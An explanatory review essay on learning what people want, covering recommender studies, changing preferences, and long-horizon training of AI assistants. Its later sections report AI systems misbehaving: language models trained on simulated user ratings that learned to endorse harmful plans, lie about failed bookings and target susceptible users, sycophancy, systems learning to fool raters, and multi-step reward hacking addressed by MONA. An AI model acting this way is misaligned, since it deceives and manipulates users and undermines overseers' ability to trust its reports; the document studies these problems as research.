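A longer field experiment found a less clear-cut difference. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) assigned 1,508 users of the film website MovieLens to six recommenders for at least a month. One learned to predict star ratings, and another positive actions, which included clicking on a film, adding it to a wish list or giving it at least four stars.

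Users of the action-trained recommender viewed more of its front page, and they took positive actions on 14.7% of those views, compared with 7.4% for the rating-trained recommender. But negative actions, such as low ratings and clicks on "not interested", were also more common, at 5.2% compared with 2.0%. Users of the action-trained recommender looked through about 73 further pages of recommendations, compared with 42 for the other group, and in the data as a whole, people who browsed more of these pages were less satisfied. They may have browsed more because they couldn't find a film.

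Stated satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two recommenders, but each question received only about 60 answers per recommender. By the rule n = 16/d², a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The experiment therefore shows that training on actions increases both kinds of activity, but it provides little evidence about satisfaction.

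Another of the six recommenders received a reward when a user came back within a week. Although this reward depended on later behaviour, it still did not measure satisfaction. The recommender did not significantly change how often people returned, and its average satisfaction score was the lowest of the six, though not significantly.

### Training on survey answers

Companies have since begun to train recommenders on what users say. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google describe a large commercial platform that asks users to rate, from one to five, items they have recently watched or read. Across more than two million ratings, people tended to rate an item higher when they had finished a larger share of it, but ratings varied widely even when people had finished exactly the same share.

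The platform gets roughly one survey answer for every few thousand items people engage with, and people answer only about 2% of the surveys it shows. So the researchers trained a network to predict the missing answers. The recommender's reward for an item was the usual engagement reward multiplied by the predicted probability that the user was satisfied, or zero if that probability was below 0.75. Without the cut-off, the recommender reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

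In a live test lasting more than a month, a separate model estimated that satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. In the surveys, five-star answers rose by 0.48% and answers of one or two stars fell by 1.89%. People also dismissed 3% fewer items, although the network had not trained on dismissals. These changes are small, but the test altered only one of several sources of candidates for the final recommendations.

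The short-video company Kuaishou continuously fed survey answers into its ranking model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the company shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. This means at most about one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

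If the model treated these rare survey answers like any other data, clicks and viewing times would outweigh them. The researchers therefore gave the answers their own small set of weights, which behavioural data can't change. The main ranking model can use what these weights have learned, and a penalty pushes its rankings toward those of the survey model. In a week-long live test in two parts of the service, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%. Viewing time also rose by about half a percent in each.

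This is a counterexample to the idea that raising satisfaction always lowers engagement. On Kuaishou, people who called a video satisfying had also watched and liked it more than usual, so satisfaction and engagement were already correlated. In the two-selves model's terms, the company seems to have found changes that made its videos better rather than harder to stop watching. But the survey appears in the middle of a video, while the user is still watching, so it may miss most of the regret the model describes.

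### Harder to predict, or only rarer?

Satisfaction may be intrinsically harder to predict than clicks, or companies may predict it less accurately only because they have fewer survey answers than clicks. Collecting as many answers as clicks would eliminate the difference only if the second explanation is right. There is little evidence on this, because few experiments have collected equal numbers of both.

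Khambatta and colleagues asked 898 people to rate the same articles by how much they actually wanted to read them and how much they ideally wanted to, then trained the same kind of model on each set of ratings. On a 100-point scale, the typical error (root mean square error) was 29.9 for actual preferences and 29.5 for ideal ones. Ideal preferences were no harder to predict, though neither prediction was very accurate.

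Their results suggest that ideals may be easier to serve in one respect. If everybody had received the single article with the highest average, it would have scored 65 on the ideal scale but only 52 on the actual scale. Personal recommendations improved on this by 3 points for ideals and by nearly 7 for actual wants. People may be more alike in what they aspire to read than in what they actually want to read. But ten articles are too few to generalize from safely, especially since the researchers picked them because people's two ratings tended to differ.

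MovieLens is the other case with plenty of both kinds of label, with about 2.1 million ratings and 2 million positive actions in a year of data. The rating model had a typical error of 0.96 stars and the action model had an AUC of 0.70, but neither figure can be converted into the other. The overlap between the labels would also make any comparison less clear, because a four-star rating counted as a positive action too.

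The Google and Kuaishou papers compare methods of predicting survey answers with one another, but they don't compare these methods with predictions of engagement. They do show that part of the difficulty comes from using the wrong inputs. In Google's tests, the item a person watched predicted her satisfaction better than the time she spent on it. If a model had only viewing times, satisfaction might look unpredictable just because viewing time is a poor measure of it.

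With one answer per 10,000 views, a service with a billion views a day would collect 100,000 answers daily, which is plenty for learning which videos people generally find satisfying. But a user who watches 100 videos a day would answer only about once every hundred days, so the developer would learn very little about how her tastes differ from other people's.

Most survey answers on Google's platform were favourable, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people respond mainly when they loved an item. If so, the answers contain a systematic error that collecting more of them would not fix, even if the surveys are shown to a random sample of users.

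A fairer test would collect equal numbers of clicks and ratings from the same people for the same items, and show some items twice. If people contradicted their own ratings more often than they reversed their clicks, no model could predict the ratings as well as the clicks. The scarcity of satisfaction labels is well documented, but the claim that satisfaction is intrinsically harder to learn remains a conjecture until someone runs such a test.

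The timing of the questions makes clear that the gap between engagement and satisfaction in these studies is also not a gap between the near and distant future.

| Study | What people judged | When they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Whether they wanted to see more such tweets | Right after the extension had collected them |
| Khambatta and colleagues | Whether an article had left them better off | Right after reading it |
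| Zhao and colleagues | The recent recommendations as a whole | After a prompt three minutes or a week after joining |
| Christakopoulou and colleagues | An item from their recent history | After using the item, at a delay the paper does not specify |
| Li and colleagues | The video they were watching | After seven seconds or halfway through |

A reader who finishes an article on personal finance and says it made her better off is making a forecast, like a student who rates a language course after one minute. Nobody checked whether she saved any money. Her answer differs from her click in the question she was answering, and perhaps in how much thought she gave it. The results therefore support asking people what they value, but they don't show that the answers predict what those people will value in a year.

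### Controls and costly signals

Surveys interrupt people, and training on the answers can teach a system to please users in the moment, as OpenAI found with its thumbs-up ratings. Users could instead tell the system what they want whenever they like. Khambatta and colleagues suggest settings that would let a person ask for more articles on retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, regardless of what she clicks on. But Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely receive such explicit signals, including clicks on "do not recommend" buttons.

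Without such controls, a user can still try to train the algorithm through her behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she has to think for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. She decides whether to start listening, but how long she continues depends on impulse. The algorithm maximizes listening time, so it favors the singer's songs.

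Suppose the calm music is worth 10 to her per recommendation and the singer is worth 8. She can refuse the singer once, get nothing in that round, and receive calm music from then on. If each future round counts γ times as much as the one before, refusing pays when

10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning span of 1/(1 − γ), which here has to exceed 5 recommendations. In general, the minimum is

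value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the singer were worth 9.5, it would be 20. The smaller the loss per song, the more patience she needs for resistance to be worthwhile. A person with less patience gives in every time, and then behaves exactly like someone who wants to hear the singer all day. In this hard case, the algorithm's default suits the many other users who do want the singer. If enough people shared her wish for calm music, less resistance could be enough.

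A button that takes a little effort to press lets her plan less far ahead. Suppose the effort lowers the value she gets by 1, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can now press the button and still accept the singer just under half the time, so the first round is worth about 4 − 1, or 3, instead of nothing. The planning span she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The effort is useful because someone who was happy with the singer would have no reason to press the button.

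The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm starts with an accurate model of how every type of user behaves. It also requires the company to provide the button and act on it, and a company that earns money from listening time may not want to. Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot that holds users' attention by validating their feelings while delaying their progress. A user of such a chatbot may not know which kind of conversation is better for her, so her signal would be unreliable.

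### Serving value that nobody measures

A recommender can sometimes serve users better even when it has no measure of their satisfaction. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that offers two items at a time. Everyone quite likes the popular items. Most people dislike the niche ones, but a few love them. Engagement measures only whether a user picks something, so an item she loves counts the same as one she barely prefers to nothing.

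If the enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement always offers two popular items, so it never identifies them. The researchers' alternative starts by offering one popular and one niche item. It continues to do this for users whose choices suggest that they love the niche, and switches everyone else to two popular items. When the service values each future visit at 99% of the one before, this policy produces 53% more value for users and 0.12% less engagement. The popular item in each mixed pair keeps most people engaged while the service learns their preferences.

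The large gain depends on how much the enthusiasts value niche items. In the main example, if one person in a hundred loves them, a niche item is worth 99 to that person and a popular item is worth 1. Nearly all the added value goes to enthusiasts, and most users gain nothing. In simulations with other distributions of enthusiasm, mixed recommendations still increased value considerably and reduced engagement only slightly.

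The model also assumes that people always pick the item they value most. Its solution helps someone who never sees what she would love, but not someone who sees both the lesson and the film and picks the film. If niche items include the most tempting ones, a policy that learns from choices would find each user's weakness more efficiently.

### When ideals flatter

A sceptic could argue the reverse, that clicks show what people enjoy. People like to think of themselves as readers of serious journalism, so their stated ideals may describe an image they want to project. If so, a recommender trained on those ideals would show people worthy articles they don't want, in the name of their welfare.

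The article experiment gives the sceptic some support. When participants chose what to read, fewer than half of those given an "ideal" recommendation accepted it, and people enjoyed these articles less. The measures that favoured the ideal recommender all relied on what people said. They said they would pay $2.19 a month for it, compared with $1.84 for the alternative, but nobody charged them. For the sake of her self-image, someone may claim to want an improving article and later claim that it improved her.

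In the Twitter study, users' considered answers about what they wanted to see seem to have included a partisan bias. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected both kinds of attack, which makes it harder to believe that stated preferences are merely high-minded. A system trained on them could show people even less from their opponents than one trained on clicks. However, the simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, and a larger pool might have offered more civil ones from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility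 toward opponents, hostile tweets became much rarer and the feed no longer leaned further toward the user's own side.

The limits people set on themselves are better evidence of what they want than their clicks or statements. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many users add break reminders to their feeds as a company increases engagement. Users who do this give up some freedom for the sake of a stated wish, which they would be less likely to do if they didn't mean it. Similarly, a student who pays for ten Portuguese lessons in advance shows that she is serious about learning the language, though she may still prefer a free evening when a lesson comes around.

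## Preferences that change during the horizon

A student who books a year of Portuguese lessons may have different preferences by the spring. She may have come to love the language, taken a job that leaves her no free evenings, or separated from her husband and lost interest in talking to his parents. Changes like these rarely happen within a minute, but over a year they give an assistant at least three possible targets: what she wanted at the start, what she wants at the end, and what she would want after careful reflection. This differs from the conflict between a film and a lesson, in which she wants both at once, because her earlier preference may be gone before the outcome arrives.

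The view a person would reach on reflection looks like the fairest target, but Armstrong gives a reason to doubt that it always exists. *Humans are not agents* describes a person who does not want to live past a hundred but will want, every year, to live until the next. Suppose an assistant manages this person's diary and has to book a meeting with one of two philosophers, one who recommends following long-term preferences and one who recommends following short-term ones. Whichever philosopher the person meets first will permanently persuade them, so the assistant decides their considered view by choosing the meeting.

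More data would not settle which meeting to book. Decades of sincere answers would show only that both wishes persist and which conclusion each philosopher leads to.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematical form. The usual model has one reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation. Theirs has a family of them, written R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. The same action can then have several scores, and somebody has to decide which of them count. Over H steps, three simple choices are:

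- real-time reward: the sum of R_θt(action at step t), where θt is her state of mind at that step
- initial reward: the sum of R_θ0(action at step t), where θ0 is her state of mind at the start
- final reward: the sum of R_θH(action at step t), where θH is her state of mind at the end

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. At each step, an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energizes her for the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. The table applies their eight candidate objectives to five steps, starting with Diana tired.

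| Objective | Whose scores count | Always nudge | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Diana's at each step | 300 | 50 | Nudge |
| Final | Diana's at the end | 500 | 50 | Nudge |
| Initial | Diana's at the start | −500 | 50 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the trainer | −500 | 50 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Diana's at each step, but the trainer may not alter how her preferences develop | Not allowed | 50 | Do nothing |
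| Myopic | Diana's now, for the next step only | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
| Privileged | Those of one state of mind picked by the developer | −500 or 500 | 50 or −500 | Depends on the pick |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible Diana must do at least as well as without the trainer | Not allowed | Allowed | Do nothing |

Five of the eight objectives leave Diana on the couch, which seems like a bad outcome. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. A recommender can leave him alone or show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer who wants more of it. The same five objectives leave Bob alone, which seems right, while the real-time and final objectives reward manipulating him. No rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can both help Diana and protect Bob, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

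In current systems, this choice is implicit. Training a recommender on total clicks resembles optimizing the real-time objective, since users click based on what they want at that moment. RLHF resembles optimizing the final objective in one respect, because judges compare answers after the answers may have influenced them. A developer who fits a reward model once and then uses it to train an assistant for long conversations comes close to optimizing the initial objective.

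The initial objective removes the direct reward for changing a person's mind, but it has other faults. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to doubt. The objective can even lead a system to push people away from their starting preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even an unhappy one. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then hates the life.

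A defender of the real-time objective could reply that Bob should have given the first step a worse score if he minded so much. With five steps, any score below −350 would have protected him. But the later, converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the two could keep making their scores more extreme indefinitely. Summing their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which no observation can confirm.

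Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob yields more reward than not influencing him if −100 + 100(H − 1) is greater than 10H, so a system will influence him if it plans three or more steps ahead, but not if it plans only one or two. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, when preferences can change once and irreversibly, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the changed person can be given a higher average reward than the unchanged one. Clickbait is the reverse case, because it increases reward for a system that looks one step ahead, while a system that plans further ahead can foresee that users will lose trust.

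The last objective in the table is the most cautious, but it still allows some influence. If tired Diana scored a nudge at 15 instead of −100, she would prefer five nudges (75) to being left alone (50). Energized Diana would agree, so the trainer could go ahead. The objective rules out useful change only when one of the possible Dianas objects, which may happen often when the change is large.

A developer could define the privileged objective as the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought better, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Carroll and colleagues object that developers cannot put anyone into that ideal state to supply labels, and that inferring those preferences from ordinary answers would require a correct model of every human bias.

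Their analysis assumes that the developer already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Even then, the developer still has to choose among objectives, so more data would not settle the choice. A real developer would also have to learn how preferences change, which requires repeated labels from the same people over time.

### Models that learned to influence users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training discovers such influence. They took language models with ordinary safety training and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the models learned to endorse users' harmful plans, agree with extreme political views and lie about failed bookings, because the simulated users rewarded these behaviors.

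When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and treated the other users properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users would hide this kind of harm, even if the sample were very large.

Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to prevent the behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying but learned to ask users whether they really wanted to make the trip. A user who drops a plan has no failed booking to complain about, so changing what she wants can be an easier way to earn a good rating than meeting her original request.

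The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment shows what training does if some people respond this way, but it doesn't measure how many people do. Most of the conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, so the experiment doesn't confirm the prediction that longer planning makes influence worse. The nearest real case is the sycophantic model that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but that episode doesn't show that users' preferences changed.

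### Four weeks with an AI companion

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that measured such changes in real people. The trial used five versions of one language model, made by adjusting its internal activity. They ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, personal disclosures and claims to have feelings. The trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version, and each person talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

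After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation while those of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen by 0.19. A developer who used only the first ratings would still have chosen the relationship-seeking versions, but would have overestimated their advantage almost threefold. If both trends had continued at these rates, the advantage would have disappeared after about 12 more conversations. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of version, and that difference stayed the same throughout the month.

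While liking faded, several measures of wanting rose. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher among users of the relationship-seeking versions and increased faster. By the end of the month, these users were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial inclination. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this measure a month later. The month of warm conversations did not measurably improve emotional health compared with the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, plausible range −0.05 to 0.05).

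Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Trends fitted to a few weekly ratings are noisy, so chance alone would put some people in this group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more reliable, and it implies one extra such person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional subjects. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so it may partly be a reaction to that loss.

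This new demand would count in the chatbot's favour under the final objective but would not count under the initial one. The trial doesn't show which objective is right, but it shows that within four weeks a chatbot can shift some of the preferences a developer might want to learn from. The researchers set the warmth themselves, so they did not show that training on ratings would produce it. However, moderate warmth had the strongest effects on appeal and attachment, and a typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the default model's warmth to that level.

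### Predicting one's own feelings

If people could foresee how they would feel, a developer could ask them at the start and allow for the change. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people in Australia forecast their feelings for the following week, and then each evening they forecast their feelings for the next day. They also reported how they felt up to nine times a day, and later recalled how they had felt on each day and over the whole week. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

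| Feelings | Forecast | Remembered afterwards | Reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, next day | 46.6 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| Positive, next week | 46.7 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Negative, next day | 29.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| Negative, next week | 39.7 | 31.6 | 23.7 |

People forecast their positive feelings about as accurately for a week as for a day. For negative feelings, the average error compared with what they reported at the time was 6 points for the next day and 16 for the next week. Part of this difference may come from practice, since people made the weekly forecast only once, before the daily surveys began. The error also depends on whether forecasts are compared with reports at the time or with later memories, because people remembered both their positive and their negative feelings during the week as stronger than they had reported at the time.

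People know their usual mood much better than they know what will change it. People who expected to feel 10 points better than others felt about 8 points better, but days that someone expected to be 10 points better than her own average were only about 2.6 points better. This is a problem for a preference learner, because a student choosing between a course and an app has to predict how each would change her life.

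People can make considerable errors when predicting their feelings about specific events. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people predicted how they would feel if others accepted or rejected their offers in an allocation task, and they overestimated their reactions by 0.34 to 0.64 standard deviations. But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which people underestimated their feelings or predicted them accurately, so a developer can't correct every forecast by the same amount.

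The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices, such as having a child, make this kind of prediction impossible. Parents learn something they could not have learned any other way, and what they care about most changes. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) tested the argument with a meta-analysis of studies on predicted happiness. People's forecasts of how happy they would be were inaccurate for both ordinary events, such as a football game, and transformative ones, such as a serious illness, but they were no worse for the transformative events.

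This is evidence against the idea that large personal changes are especially hard to foresee, but it concerns only happiness. A woman could correctly predict that having a child would leave her about as happy as before and still not foresee that she would stop caring about promotion, which an assistant planning her career would need to know. The comparison also assumes that being transformative is the only systematic difference between the two kinds of event.

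### Values that last for years

Some preferences change much more slowly. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and measured how important they considered nine broad values, such as security, achievement and care for others. The researchers ranked people by how much each value mattered to them. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart and 0.44 over the full 12 years.

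The correlation was about 0.53 whether the surveys were one year apart or three. If people's values had been drifting steadily, it should have been lower over the longer interval, so most of the disagreement between surveys was probably noise in the answers. If the noise was equally large in every survey, the 12-year correlation of 0.44 implies that about 83% (0.44/0.53) of the stability found over the shorter intervals remained. A developer can reduce the noise, and therefore this part of the difficulty, by asking more questions.

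Each person's ranking of the nine values was also fairly stable, with a median correlation of 0.70 over the 12 years. That figure overstates how stable individual differences are, because most people rank care for others above power in any year. A system that assigned everybody the average order would get much of each person's ranking right.

Other studies broadly agree:

- In the German data analysed in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, correlations between successive surveys ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 and mostly rose as participants, who were about 21 at the start, grew older.
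- *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two surveys, and average values hardly moved despite the upheaval.
- Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australians for two years and found that the values people considered more important tended to be the more stable ones.

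Moods are a useful comparison for momentary wants, though not quite the same thing. In the data from Moeck and colleagues, about 52% of the variation in positive mood was between people and the rest was within them. This implies that two reports from the same person at random moments in a single week would correlate at about 0.52, roughly the same as two ratings of a broad value made a year or more apart. A system can therefore rely on an old answer about whether someone cares about her family for much longer than one about whether she feels like company tonight, so some long-horizon preferences should be easier to learn than short-horizon ones.

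The advantage is smaller for younger people. Among the Dutch millennials, the average correlation for the order of the nine values was 0.48, compared with 0.64 among baby boomers. Even a stable value, like the general wish to be healthy, does not settle most practical choices.

### Change or noise

Judgments about particular cases can change within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

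Some of this inconsistency appeared within a single session, so elapsed time can't explain all of it. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 people who were least stable on both measures, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate over later sessions. Its average error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. Much of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict the answers of people who contradict themselves.

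Other participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case an AI should follow their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so the developer could not find out which explanation is right by collecting more of them.

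The researchers therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. If the student stops attending her course in the fifth month, her attendance record doesn't show whether she no longer cares about the language or is just exhausted after a bad winter. An assistant that asked her could cancel the course in the first case and find her a later start date in the second.

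## Whether preferences learned over short horizons extend to long ones

Developers want an assistant to learn in training how to act over months, but they can rarely train it over periods that long. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a company that wants a model to maximize the company's profit over the next year. The company could let the model act, wait a year, reward it according to the profit and repeat, but it wouldn't have time to do this often. If training takes 1,000 rounds and each round builds on the one before, the waits add up to about 17 hours if feedback takes a minute and a thousand years if it takes a year. Running many copies of the model at once gives more feedback per round but doesn't shorten the rounds.

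Developers therefore train mostly on short tasks and rely on what the system learns there to extend to long ones.

### Helping people stay in control

Christiano has suggested that an assistant may not need to learn people's long-term preferences. People have fairly clear short-term preferences about things that help with almost any long-term goal, such as staying in control of their AI systems, understanding their situation and acquiring resources. An assistant could learn these preferences well and pursue them as capably as it can, while its users decide how to use the control and resources. The student's assistant would tell her honestly how she was progressing, make sure she could still cancel the course, and save her time and money, without having to know how many evenings with her children she would give up for fluent Portuguese.

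These preferences are "short-term" because they concern the assistant's next actions, although people value control and resources for what they make possible later. Christiano sees several advantages in learning them. The assistant can keep asking questions as circumstances change, so it doesn't have to guess what people would want in a world unlike the one it trained in. A good assistant can also help people avoid errors in their thinking and make very sophisticated plans. He acknowledges that machines may eventually make much better long-term plans than people, and that people will want to use them.

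*Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Hubinger, 2019) describes how training might produce such an assistant. (Corrigibility is, roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it.) The model starts with a rough idea of what its user wants in the near term. She wants, among other things, an assistant that corrects its mistakes about her, so acting on the rough idea leads the model to improve it. This works only if training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that distinguishes her short-term preferences from her long-term ones and is willing to revise its idea of them.

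Hubinger argues for the second half of this condition. A model that trusts a person's beliefs about what she wants more than its own has a reason to revise its beliefs. Most training should favour this kind of trust because it helps a model correct its biases. He gives no similar argument that a model would separate the two kinds of preference. He also wants developers to verify the property by inspecting the model's workings, since verifying it from behaviour would require testing every possible input.

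In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai asked for three things:

- a definition of "short-term preferences"
- a verifiable way for a model to learn only these, or to tell them apart from long-term preferences after learning both
- an explanation of why serving people's own understanding of their short-term preferences is enough to avoid an existential catastrophe

Dai has doubts about the last point because people may not recognise a valuable resource. The student would count her savings as a resource, but perhaps not her husband's grandmother, who would happily talk to her on the phone every week. People may also lose control without noticing, for instance when an AI's argument changes their minds. Dai adds that an assistant limited to its user's understanding of resources and control might lose out to rival systems with a superhuman understanding of both.

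The assistant needs to know about the distant future even to follow the preference "keep me in control." Suppose it offers to translate all of the student's calls with her in-laws. She can switch it off whenever she likes, so on any given day she seems to be in control. But after a year she may have stopped studying the language, and switching it off would end the conversation. Whether today's offer leaves her in control depends on how her habits develop over months, and the proposal was supposed to work without that kind of forecast.

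A defender could answer that Christiano means preferences on reflection, so what counts is how she would judge the offer after thinking about where it leads. That helps with the definition, but it makes labels hard to collect again, because her quick verdict is no longer enough to establish what she prefers. The proposal still makes the task smaller, because the assistant has to foresee only what threatens her ability to change course, rather than everything that could make her year go well. As long as she keeps that ability, she can reverse many of the assistant's other mistakes.

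### Distant goals and goals that are hard to measure

Christiano and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have debated what systems trained on short tasks will aim for on long ones. Christiano had warned that powerful systems trained by trial and error could steer society toward easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime instead of actual crime. Ngo replied that trial and error is very difficult on real tasks with slow feedback, so he expected developers to teach reasoning skills on tasks with quick feedback and then transfer them. If so, he saw little reason for a system that understands the world well to favour easily measured goals on long tasks. He argued that people in an unfamiliar field can learn sophisticated aims from spoken instructions and don't pursue only what is measured.

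Ngo also stressed how different long tasks are from short ones. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling her things, while over a year it might mean doing original research. A goal learned from the ten-minute task is too loosely specified to determine what a system would do with a year. Ngo thought a general motive to follow instructions was more likely to carry over to long tasks, because developers could teach it with examples from many kinds of task. That motive also isn't strongly biased toward what is easy to measure.

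Christiano answered that the same examples could teach a different motive, to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two motives lead to the same behaviour until the system has a chance to fool the rater, and then the second earns more reward. Ngo responded that a system is bad at fooling people for most of its training, so it should learn the honest motive first.

They disagreed less about whether planning ability would extend. Christiano listed several ways in which a system that plans well over 100 days might cope with 10,000. It could acquire money and influence today and plan again tomorrow, or apply its short-range predictions repeatedly. If training can stretch tasks from one second to one month, a factor of about 2.6 million, then going from one month to two years is only another factor of 24. But he thought it did not follow that a system would also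 generalize from goals people can measure to goals they can't.

The language course shows why these are separate problems:

| | Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Whether she finished the lesson | Whether the assistant treated her with respect |
| Next year | Her score in a conversation test | Whether she feels closer to her in-laws |

An assistant trained on a student's weekly quiz scores might learn to raise her test score next year. That would extend what it learned to a longer horizon, but it would give no reason to expect the assistant to treat her with respect. Respect is hard to train even though its horizon is short, because a flattering assistant can get the same ratings as a respectful one.

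Informal reports about current models are also consistent with the difficulty of checking mattering separately from length. The post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing. Such a task may take only a few minutes. This is one heavy user's impression rather than a controlled comparison.

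Ngo trusted checks made after training more than Christiano did. Developers can devote far more resources to evaluating one finished system than to each training example, and they can follow its effects for years. A system that never trained on these checks has had little chance to learn to fool them. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods that also do well on the slow checks, which would turn those checks into targets. He thought 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was a realistic amount of data for this. In his view, a one-week evaluation and a one-year evaluation differ only in degree, and both differ from what people really care about, which nobody can define cleanly. Ngo thought selecting systems by their results after a year would be too slow to have much influence.

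The sycophantic model that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fits parts of both views. The company's tests with users relied on the same kind of rating as the training, and they did not detect the problem. Some expert testers, whose impressions were not part of the training signal, did notice something.

Neither Christiano nor Ngo claimed to know how systems would turn out. Christiano put the chance that a motive such as helpfulness would extend well, if people really tried, at between 25% and 75%. He wasn't sure that he and Ngo disagreed much about the numbers.

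### A far-sighted overseer and a short-sighted learner

A developer could also leave the foresight to the judge. An overseer approves or disapproves of each step according to where she expects it to lead, and the system learns to take steps she approves of, without training on what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the two training rules are:

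ordinary reinforcement learning: maximize reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: maximize reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. MONA aims to prevent hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one. Suppose an assistant writes a Portuguese test in September and then prepares a student for it. An easy test gets a reward of 0.7 in September and leads to a reward of 0.9 for the student's result. A demanding test gets 0.8 and leads to 0.6. Ordinary training counts both rewards, so it favours the easy test by 1.6 to 1.4. MONA trains the September action only on the September reward, so it favours the demanding test.

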